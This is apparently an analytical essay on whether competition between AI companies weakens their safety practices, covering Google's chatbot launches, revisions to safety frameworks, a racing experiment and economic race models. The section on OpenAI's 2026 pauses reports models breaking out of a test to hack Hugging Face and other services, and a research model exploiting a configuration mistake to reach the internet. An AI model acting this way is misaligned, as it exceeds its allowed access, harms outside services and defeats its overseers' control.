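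Over the same period, ChatGPT grew to more than 100 million daily users at the end of 2024 and passed a billion monthly users by June 2026. In March 2025 Google estimated that people sent ChatGPT 1.2 billion queries a day, compared with 140 million for its own Gemini app. Many of those were requests to write code or draft a letter, which would never have gone to a search engine.

The best-known evidence that people use chatbots in addition to search comes from the web-traffic firm Similarweb. *Is AI Replacing Search?* found that 95% of ChatGPT's users also used Google in September 2025, and again in May 2026. The underlying counts in Search Engine Journal are 461 million out of 494 million users, which is 93%, but the difference hardly matters.

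The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly everybody online uses Google at some point, and almost any group of internet users would show a similar overlap. Someone who used to search Google thirty times a month and now searches it once, taking every other question to ChatGPT, still counts as a user of both. Search Engine Journal points out that the report does not measure whether particular kinds of question have moved away from Google. The report also leaves out desktop apps and AI features inside other apps, which Similarweb itself thinks are more likely to replace searches.

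The share of Google's users who also visit ChatGPT is more useful, because it gives a rough limit on how much Google can have lost. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost All ChatGPT Users Also Use Google* (2025) reports that this share was 14.3% in August 2025. If each of those users had moved half of their searches to ChatGPT, and they searched about as much as everybody else, Google would have lost about 7% of its searches. At average prices that is roughly $16 billion a year, which could be hidden by the $26.4 billion growth in search revenue in 2025. The true loss is probably much smaller, partly because people often ask chatbots questions that attract few advertisers.

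Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified in the search case in May 2025 that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years. He thought people were using AI apps instead, though he said the apps would have to improve to compete with Google. Apple earns a share of Google's revenue from those searches, which gave it an interest in persuading the judge that Google already had serious rivals. Elizabeth Reid, who by then ran Google's search division, testified that Google searches in the United States had risen by 1.5% to 2% since the company introduced AI Overviews. Cue and Reid could both be right, because people also search in Google's own app and in other browsers.

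Judge Mehta of the District Court weighed this evidence in September 2025. He found that no existing rival had taken market share from Google, that chatbots were "not yet close to replacing" search engines, and that they were not yet taking commercial queries. But he also found the market for chatbots highly competitive. Sissie Hsiao, who had run the Gemini app, testified that she had not seen fiercer competition in more than twenty years in technology.

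These findings help explain why the two sides disagree. The "too big to care" view describes Google in search, where it was an incumbent with no serious rival. In chatbots, Google was a challenger. OpenAI estimated its own share of the American chatbot market at 85% in December 2024, compared with 7% for Gemini. Whether Google had to hurry depends on how much of the search market it expected chatbots to absorb.

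### What Google feared

In December 2022, Google's managers had to act on what they expected, because they could not know the company's 2025 revenue. Suppose they thought there was a one in ten chance that chatbots would take thirty percentage points of the search market. Each point was worth about $1.8 billion a year at the time, so the expected loss was more than $5 billion a year. That is enough to make a company hurry, even though the loss would probably never happen.

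The court acted on a similar expectation. The government wanted Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused, mainly because Google had not used Chrome to carry out its illegal agreements. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) reports that the growing threat from AI also helped Google avoid the most severe outcomes. If a judge who had heard months of testimony could give weight to a loss that had not yet happened, Google's managers could reasonably do the same a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

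No witness at the first trial, in autumn 2023, testified that AI products were a near-term threat to search engines. Google had good reason to call such a witness, since a company with a dangerous new rival looks less like a monopolist. The American Action Forum notes that ChatGPT did not exist when the two sides were gathering their evidence, which may explain why there was no such testimony. Another possible explanation is that Google's alarm had already faded.

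Google may also have kept its customers because it released AI early. If so, its stable market share shows that the response worked, but we can't infer from it what would have happened if Google had waited. EMARKETER's *Google seeks to reinvent search as AI competition intensifies with OpenAI* (2026) quotes the firm's analyst Nate Elliott, who says Google wins by "convincing people that they don't need to go to a different place" for AI answers.

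The timing gives this view some support. For almost eighteen months between ChatGPT's release and the general launch of AI Overviews, most people who opened Google saw the ordinary page of links, while ChatGPT was free. Google offered Bard only as a separate product, and its successor still had just 7% of the American chatbot market at the end of 2024. If chatbots had been about to draw most users away from Google's search engine, much of the loss should have appeared in those months. Similarweb's figures, which Stan Ventures' *ChatGPT Isn't Replacing Google Search* reproduces, suggest that early interest in ChatGPT even faded for a while. The share of Google's visitors who also visited ChatGPT reached 5.7% in April and May 2023 and fell to 5.0% by July.

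This is fairly strong evidence that Google could have held Bard back for another six months without losing much of its search business. It is much weaker evidence about AI Overviews. Early chatbots could not answer questions about events after their training, but later ones look up current web pages before they reply, which makes them far better substitutes for a search engine. By February 2026, about 14% of Google's visitors also used ChatGPT. If Google had still offered only links in 2026, it might well have lost many users.

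Google's later progress in chatbots also suggests that being late did the company less harm than its managers feared. The Gemini app once had a small fraction of ChatGPT's use, but by October 2026 it had a billion users. Google's existing products helped, but incumbents usually have such products, so its progress still supports the view that they can wait without serious harm.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

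Google's internal forecasts would help most in explaining why it launched AI products when it did. Its staff track how many searches chatbots take from its search engine, according to testimony in the case. If managers approved launches when those estimates were rising and delayed them when the estimates were flat, fear of losing customers drove the decisions. If the estimates were always small and the launches went ahead anyway, pressure from investors or indifference would be better explanations. The leaked material from December 2022 shows alarm but includes no forecast of lost searches.

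Outsiders could get some evidence on whether AI Overviews kept people from leaving Google by studying countries where the feature arrived late. If it did, users there should have moved more of their questions to ChatGPT than similar users in the United States did. A study would need records of what the same people asked on each service over time, because the number of visitors the two sites share doesn't show whether people moved their questions from one to the other.

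The remedies in the search case may provide another test. They bar Google from making exclusive deals for its search engine or the Gemini app and require it to share some of its search data with qualified competitors for six years. This should make it easier for Google's customers to leave. Google should then test its products more thoroughly if it was careless because it had no rivals, and less thoroughly if rivals make it hurry. Both effects could appear together, with Google taking more care over errors that users notice and less over dangers that they don't. New safety laws could also obscure either effect.

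The test has hardly begun. Mehta issued his final judgment in December 2025 (Winston & Strawn, *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*, 2025), and preparations for the data sharing were still dragging on at the end of October 2026 (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026). Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to end Google's payments to Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026), while Google maintains that it earned its dominance. The court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026), so the remedies could change before competitors have made much use of them.

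## Whether competition has reduced safety work at AI companies

Google relaxed its launch standards for Bard on faults such as bias and false answers. This does not show whether competition has also reduced the testing of frontier models for more serious dangers.

Any reduction is hard to measure because a company's safety work can grow even while competition limits it. Suppose a company employs 50 safety testers one year and 120 the next, but would have employed 200 without rivals (invented figures). It has 80 fewer testers because of competition, but outsiders see only that the team has more than doubled.

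### An experiment on racing

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid pairs of strangers to play two companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points that round. A player who chose it against a safe rival got 2.4 points and the rival got 0.6, while two unsafe players got 2 each and two safe players got 1 each. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so games lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

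The winner, but not the loser, then risked losing everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The table gives the points that players could expect if neither ever changed their choice.

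| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, a player earns more by developing unsafely, whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, a player does best by copying the rival, as in the middle range of the model by Choi and colleagues. If both players develop unsafely at 90%, they give up almost everything they could have earned.

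Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed 338 of them, in 172 pairs. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that people's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Players may have cared more about winning than about the odds of keeping the prize, since the difference between 59 points and 6.8 was worth only about a pound.

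The contrast with the 10% group is weak evidence too. The researchers added that group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once they adjusted for nationality, age and other characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The evidence is mixed on whether the player who was behind cut safety, as the paper's title suggests. Under the rules, the player who has made more unsafe choices is always ahead, which explains why winners had chosen unsafe development more often than losers. A fairer comparison is between the next choices of players who have just had the same kind of round. For a player who would be equally likely to choose either option in a level race, the estimated chance of an unsafe choice after a round in which both players were safe is 57% if the player is one step behind and 43%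 if one step ahead. After a round in which both were unsafe, it is 45% for the player behind and 55% for the player ahead. The first of these effects is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis also accounts for each player's first-round choice.

A rival's last move predicted behaviour better. When the race was level and players had just made a safe choice, their odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. An increase of that size would turn a 50% chance into 65%. But in the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline tendency to choose unsafe development, the ratio is only 1.3 and falls just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may come from pairs who chose unsafe development from the beginning.

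These results give modest support to the third step of the pressure argument, that one firm's risky release leads another to follow. They can't show how much competition reduces safety, because no participant developed the technology without a rival. The setback also hurt only the person who took the risk, whereas an unsafe model may mostly hurt other people.

### Shorter tests and missing reports

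In April 2025, OpenAI faced criticism for compressing its safety testing and for releasing the language model GPT-4.1 without the usual safety documentation, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. The complaint about testing is hard to judge without knowing how long the testers had and how long they needed. Missing documentation is easier to confirm, but a company can test a model without publishing the results.

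OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own rules for handling severe dangers, leaves room for such omissions. In the version it published that month, OpenAI promised to release test results for "major deployments". The rules cover every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but cover an incremental update only if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. A company in a hurry could therefore save time by deciding that a model is a minor update and needs no separate report, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether that judgement was honest.

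The same version made automated tests the routine check. Slower work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, follows if the advisory group asks for it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wanted assessments that could keep pace with rapid development. Automated tests can also be better at finding rare faults. Human testers would probably miss a dangerous answer that occurs once in a million, while a program that tries a million questions has a 63% chance of finding it. But the program finds only faults it has been taught to recognise, and these did not include flattery, OpenAI's "blind spot" that same month. OpenAI also promised outside evaluations only when "available and feasible", a condition that is hard to meet a week before a launch.

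OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as one of the severe dangers it tests every frontier model for. It said persuasion risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and mostly needed solutions at the level of society. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used its models after release. This reduced at least one kind of safety work before launch, but OpenAI did not give competition as the reason.

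In October 2024, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months of improvements to six. According to a change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it had found that the shorter interval forced its teams to assess models often rather than thoroughly. If that explanation is right, Anthropic did not reduce the frequency to save effort. Counting tests or days would make the change look like a cut in safety work, even if the testing improved.

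### OpenAI's code red

By late 2025 Google was challenging OpenAI, the incumbent in chatbots. Google released its Gemini 3 model that November and put it into search faster than any previous model. On 1 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo to employees. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025), citing the news site The Information's account of the memo, reports that Altman moved resources to ChatGPT, postponed other projects, including advertising, and promised to release a new reasoning model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own evaluations.

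ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, while Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users in October. OpenAI was still ahead, but Goldman points out that the company hoped to raise another $100 billion and needed to increase revenue to satisfy investors.

Although the memo is good evidence that OpenAI was under pressure, it is poor evidence that safety work suffered. A company can finish a product sooner by taking engineers off advertising, which sets back advertising rather than safety. In 2022 a Google manager suggested that a lower fairness score might be acceptable, but no comparable remark has emerged from OpenAI's code red. The promised date is more worrying, because a company that has told its staff to expect a release next week will find it awkward to act on a bad test result. But OpenAI may have finished its tests before Altman wrote the memo.

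### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all state in their safety rules that their actions may depend on what other developers do. These clauses show that the companies take competitive pressure seriously enough to plan for it.

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. Models at the High level need adequate safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development. Fortune reported that until April 2025 the company had said it would not release any model above "medium risk". Its new framework permits the release of riskier models with safeguards, and adds a clause that applies if another developer releases a comparable system without them. OpenAI could then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires, but only after rigorously confirming that the other developer has released such a system.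 It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay "more protective than the other AI developer".

Fortune's report on criticism of the clause included a response from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that also helped fund the racing experiment. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* stresses the conditions. These prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but they allow its safeguards to fall to a little above those of the most careless competitor with a comparable model. If OpenAI's protection were 80 on some scale and a newcomer's were 20, OpenAI could drop to 21 and still keep its promise to stay more protective. The only other constraint would be OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

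That judgement assumes that an attacker needs only one model that will help. If a rival's model already explains how to make a pathogen, a refusal by OpenAI's model prevents little, because the attacker can use the rival's. The same reasoning doesn't apply when a parent asks ChatGPT for a Tylenol dose, because a wrong answer can do harm whatever other chatbots say. So the argument for relaxing safeguards is strongest for deliberate misuse, which includes some of the worst harms. It also depends on the two models being equally capable and equally easy to reach. A better model, or one that a billion people already use, may add considerable danger even when a worse one has no safeguards.

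In February 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether organizations "across the field adopt similar protocols". In an announcement that month, Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem", because one firm's precautions do much less good if others do not take them. The sentence about adoption no longer appears in the overview of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. But Google may consider what other public models can do when it decides whether a model's risk of misuse is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and poorly protected, Google writes, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

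Unlike OpenAI's clause, that passage doesn't require Google to announce that a rival's conduct affected the decision, or to stay safer than the rival, so an outsider could find it hard to tell whether Google had ever relied on it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent assessment, welcomes the higher security standard in the new version but finds that Google still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

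### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had made a stronger safety commitment than its rivals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original 2023 policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The 2023 policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

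Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, replaces the unconditional commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and gives a collective action problem as the reason. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

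An appendix states when Anthropic would still delay. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, which currently means roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. If a competitor has found a better precaution that costs no more, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

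Under its new policy, Anthropic does not promise to delay when competitors are close and careless, which is the situation at the centre of the pressure argument. It does say it will maintain or improve its existing protections against weapons misuse whatever others do, and the policy adds published risk reports every three to six months, some of them reviewed by outsiders. The company gave up a promise about future models but did not, on paper, reduce the safeguards it already had.

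Anthropic itself gives competition as the reason, which makes this the most direct evidence that rivals have weakened a company's safety commitments. The evidence still concerns expected pressure, since Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The difficulty of the safety measures probably mattered too. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends measures that include security strong enough to stop the best-resourced attackers, and it calls its own research towards that goal a "moonshot". A pledge to pause until such security exists could therefore mean a very long pause. If the measures were cheap and ready to use, Anthropic could adopt them without worrying much about its rivals.

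People who follow Anthropic disagree about how much its policy changed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, calls version 3.0 the most significant update so far. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author takes "significant responsibility" for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. It concedes that people could easily get a different impression and that Anthropic is responsible for that. A commenter on the post replies that if the policy depended on what other companies did, it could have said so from the start, and calls the move to a conditional policy "massive". The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments. He thinks the Wall Street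 Journal oversimplified when it blamed competitive pressure, but was not wrong.

The commenter has the better argument about what readers would have understood. But the warning in the earlier versions is also relevant to competition, because it means Anthropic expected from the beginning that it might not keep the pledge if it were the only company bound by it. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, still had an appendix on competitors.

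### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI slowed AI training on its own in the summer of 2026. In July its models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

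According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI said it paused the training run because of the break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. The framework requires safeguards during development at that level, so OpenAI was applying its own rule. A voluntary standard can therefore affect what a company does even when competitors are close. However, the company still controls such a standard, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time.

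OpenAI wrote that its new precautions came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". It extended automatic monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and told its teams to pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. Monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts the slowdown with Meta's conduct, so OpenAI seems not to have waited for its rivals to stop.

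But pausing training is different from delaying a release. OpenAI kept working on products for customers, according to Fortune, so it gave up some future progress without taking anything away from its users. It restarted the large training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

Another interruption followed that month, when OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal research model exploited a configuration mistake and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, with internet access blocked during training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*, which cites Channel NewsAsia. On 23 October, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in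 OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI had therefore resumed work before all the weaknesses were known. It may have acted hastily, or the findings may only reflect that people who search a large computer system hard enough usually find vulnerabilities.

In the model by Choi and colleagues, an incident can stop a race. In the earlier example, both firms release early if the first to release keeps 80% of the market. If a break-in raises their estimate of the chance that a system is unsafe from 20% to 24%, each does better by waiting, whatever the other does. Competition has not changed, but the expected loss from a failure now exceeds the gain from releasing early. OpenAI's behaviour fits this pattern, and the effect would fade once the company believed it had fixed the problem.

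The year's other delays are harder to interpret. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within the limits of its task. That is a safety fault, but it would also annoy business customers, so safety and product quality were both reasons to shelve the release. Mark Zuckerberg cited safety and security for Meta's delay of a Muse model, but he did so while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together, and the example suited that argument.

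Google first offered its Gemini 4 Argon model to a restricted group. Restricting access limits the damage a bad model can do, but it is also a sensible way to ration scarce computing power. Google DeepMind's framework even permits a low-risk release to a few trusted testers without first fully assessing the model for dangerous capabilities.

### Whether competition was the cause

OpenAI had strong competitors both when it loosened its rules in April 2025 and when it paused training in August 2026, so competition alone can't explain the change. The obvious difference is that in 2026 its own models had broken into other companies' systems. A company under pressure can evidently still be cautious when a danger is visible and it would be blamed for the harm. This is less reassuring for biological weapons, because there may be no such warning.

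Anthropic knows why it changed the policy, so its account deserves more weight than outsiders' guesses. But blaming competition is also more flattering than saying the safeguards were too hard to build. Anthropic's future conduct could help show which explanation is right, because the policy promises to delay a highly capable model when the company has a significant lead, and also when all its competitors have contained the risk. If Anthropic kept those promises at a real sacrifice, that would support its claim that competition was the obstacle. If it found reasons to go ahead anyway, difficulty or money would be the better explanation.

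The second of those promises is also relevant to the remedy. A common standard that required every competitor to prove its most capable models safe would create the conditions under which Anthropic has agreed to wait. This gives some support to the fourth step of the pressure argument, but the evidence is only one company's written promise.

To judge whether competition has reduced testing, outsiders would need the companies' schedules. For each model, they would need to know when the company finished training it, which tests it had planned, and which it completed before release. If companies regularly dropped planned tests in the weeks after a rival's surprise launch, but seldom at other times, competition would be the likely cause. For OpenAI's code red, outsiders would need to compare the tests OpenAI had planned for its new reasoning model before Gemini 3 appeared with those it had finished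 when it released the model.

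## What a safety rule must do to slow a race

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because it feared that pausing alone would leave less careful companies in the lead. If one company's restraint achieves very little, that fear was reasonable, and the remedy has to cover every company. But if companies can watch and respond to one another, they may be able to slow down without a law. Economists modelled both possibilities in 2026, while the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slower pace.

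Most of this work is about how fast companies develop AI, whereas the pressure argument is about when they release it. A rule that slows development may do little to delay release, and vice versa.

### What one company can achieve alone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each have an AI system able to automate the engineering side of AI research and are racing to build one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Finishing early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize worth half of everything the industry stands to gain. But if any company loses control of its AI, all three lose everything.

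The danger grows as the systems become more capable and as the companies improve them faster, and it shrinks as safety research accumulates. Gan adds up this danger over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard, H, so the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance.

Slowing down usually reduces the hazard, because safety research has more time to catch up. If the three companies decided together, they would weigh that benefit only against being paid later, and would accept another month of delay if it cut H by at least 0.0025. A company deciding alone requires a larger reduction, for two reasons. Its own delay achieves only a third of the reduction that a delay by all three would, which triples the requirement to 0.0075. Its delay also improves its rivals' chances of winning the prize, which adds another 0.075. It will therefore slow down only if a month's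 delay by all three would cut H by about 0.083, which is 33 times what they would require if they decided together.

The table shows the effects of these incentives. The common rule sets the same research share for all three companies, chosen to maximise their joint profit. The two approximate figures come from Gan's formula for the length of the period.

| What happens | Share of computing power spent on research | Months until the final system | Chance of catastrophe |
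|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One company slows down alone | 0.06% (35% at its rivals) | 69 (about 20 at its rivals) | 57% |
| All three must spend 25% on safety | 75% | about 16 | 53.6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |

If only one company adopted the pace of the common rule, it would achieve 27% of the rule's reduction, or 18 percentage points. But it would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one third to about 1%.

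A promise by all three companies to keep to the slow pace would not hold either, because each would gain by speeding up while the others kept their word. Gan assumes that a company chooses its research share only once, so no company in the model can respond to a broken promise.

Requiring more safety research helps less than one might expect. If every company has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the work becomes less dangerous, so they all race faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1%.

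### How the results depend on the inputs

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model, which Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes as illustrative. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half of their computing power on research, then set the reward for speed at the level that would make them do so. The model therefore estimates how much companies racing at this speed would slow down under other arrangements, but it isn't evidence that they race this fast.

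Most changes to these inputs alter the size of the results but not their direction. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the race takes 36 months instead of 18, the rule lengthens it to 84 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4%. If the prize is a quarter of what is at stake instead of half, and being early matters as much as before, racing companies spend only about 8% on research and the chance of catastrophe without a rule is 49%.

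The model fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12% or the race takes less than about 13 months, because no reward for speed would then make companies settle on a research share of 50%. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5% to 10%. Those estimates are for AI development in general, and a race at full speed should be more dangerous, but they are low enough that 75% looks pessimistic.

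It is also hard to imagine a government imposing the common rule, because a research share of 0.06% is close to a halt. The companies finish at all only because Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. After 69 months they have about 2,900 times as much as they began with, and 0.06% of that is more than three times as much as half of their original computing power. The version that allows at most a year's delay is easier to imagine, but it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, only somewhat lower than under the 25% safety requirement.

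Gan's breakdown of the causes may be more useful than the totals. If the prize no longer depended on speed, but each company still ignored the danger to the others, the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. If each company bore the full danger of its own research but still competed for the prize, the chance would be 33%. Either change would greatly reduce the risk. Liability for harm addresses the failure to count the danger to others, while a common rule addresses both causes. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the order reverses, and ignoring the danger to others matters more on average than the prize.

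The race would also end if every company published all its research findings immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. Choi and colleagues suggested something similar when they proposed public support for open models. But Gan notes that companies keep some research private and delay their releases, and that foreign rivals can read the findings too.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Microsoft, Google's main challenger in search, did not sign.

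Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. First, each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, both during training and after release, especially with regard to cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, but the accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method.

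It sets no penalties either, though it allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company can still choose its own speed and gains as much as before by speeding up. The audits could lead companies to do more or better safety research, but the model suggests that they would lose part of the benefit by speeding up. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace, but only to 66% once the companies sped up in response. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this, since the law would still let each company choose its speed.

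This conclusion follows almost directly from Gan's assumption that an audit can raise safety effort but can't delay a company. If auditors instead found a serious fault that took four months to fix, a company level with two rivals would have a 27% chance of winning rather than 33%, by Gan's formula for the prize. A company that expected such audits would have a reason to build more carefully from the start. The accord could have this effect only if companies stop work when an auditor objects, and it has no penalty for a company that carries on.

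### Slowing development and preventing an unsafe release

A rule can relieve the pressure on Google to release a chatbot it thinks is unready, even if the rule doesn't slow research. In the release model by Choi and colleagues, both firms already have a finished system, so the rule only has to forbid release until the system has passed its tests.

Companies would still race to build systems under such a rule. If every system had to spend three months with an auditor, a company that finished a month before its rival would still reach the market a month earlier. But no company could win customers by cutting the audit short, and that is most of what one would want from a rule meant to address problems like a search assistant giving wrong doses of Tylenol.

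A company that signed the accord should have its controls audited and fix any problems found, but it has not promised to hold a product back until then. In March 2023 two of Google's reviewers recommended blocking Bard, and the company released it that month anyway. An outside auditor would be harder to overrule quietly, particularly if a board committee also received the report. But the accord does not require companies to publish the results, so customers and rivals may never learn that an auditor objected.

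A rule about release comes too late to prevent other dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and most of them were running a model that OpenAI had never released. The accord has an advantage over a pre-release requirement here because it covers monitoring during training and asks companies to make sure their models do not break into other systems.

### When rivals can hold each other back

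In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can respond to each other. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster is possible only if the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. It can then strike at any time, and it ends both firms' profits for good. Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

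Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The outcome depends on the hazard the firms face if they race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent pacing is not stable.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

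One of the paper's examples uses α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the firms are ahead of safety, each firm's future is worth 0.40 times its current profit when both pace and 0.345 times when both race. Both would rather pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. If the hazard is only 0.4, racing is worth 0.417 times current profit and the firms no longer pace.

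Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm gains less by running ahead of safety. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a hazard of 0.4, which was too low to support pacing before, is now high enough. Pacing also has to begin early. If the leading firm is already far ahead of safety, it keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

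In the middle range, pacing lasts because each firm knows that if it starts to race, its rival will too. That threat works only if the rival notices. AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell, so a firm could speed up in secret and build a lead before anybody reacted. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay between developing a model and revealing it. With the values above and a hazard of 0.9, pacing survives a delay of up to about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, which is only moderately above the first cutoff, the limit is about 0.09. The unit is arbitrary, but the ratio means that at the lower hazard, firms must learn of a rival's new model about seven times sooner for pacing to last.

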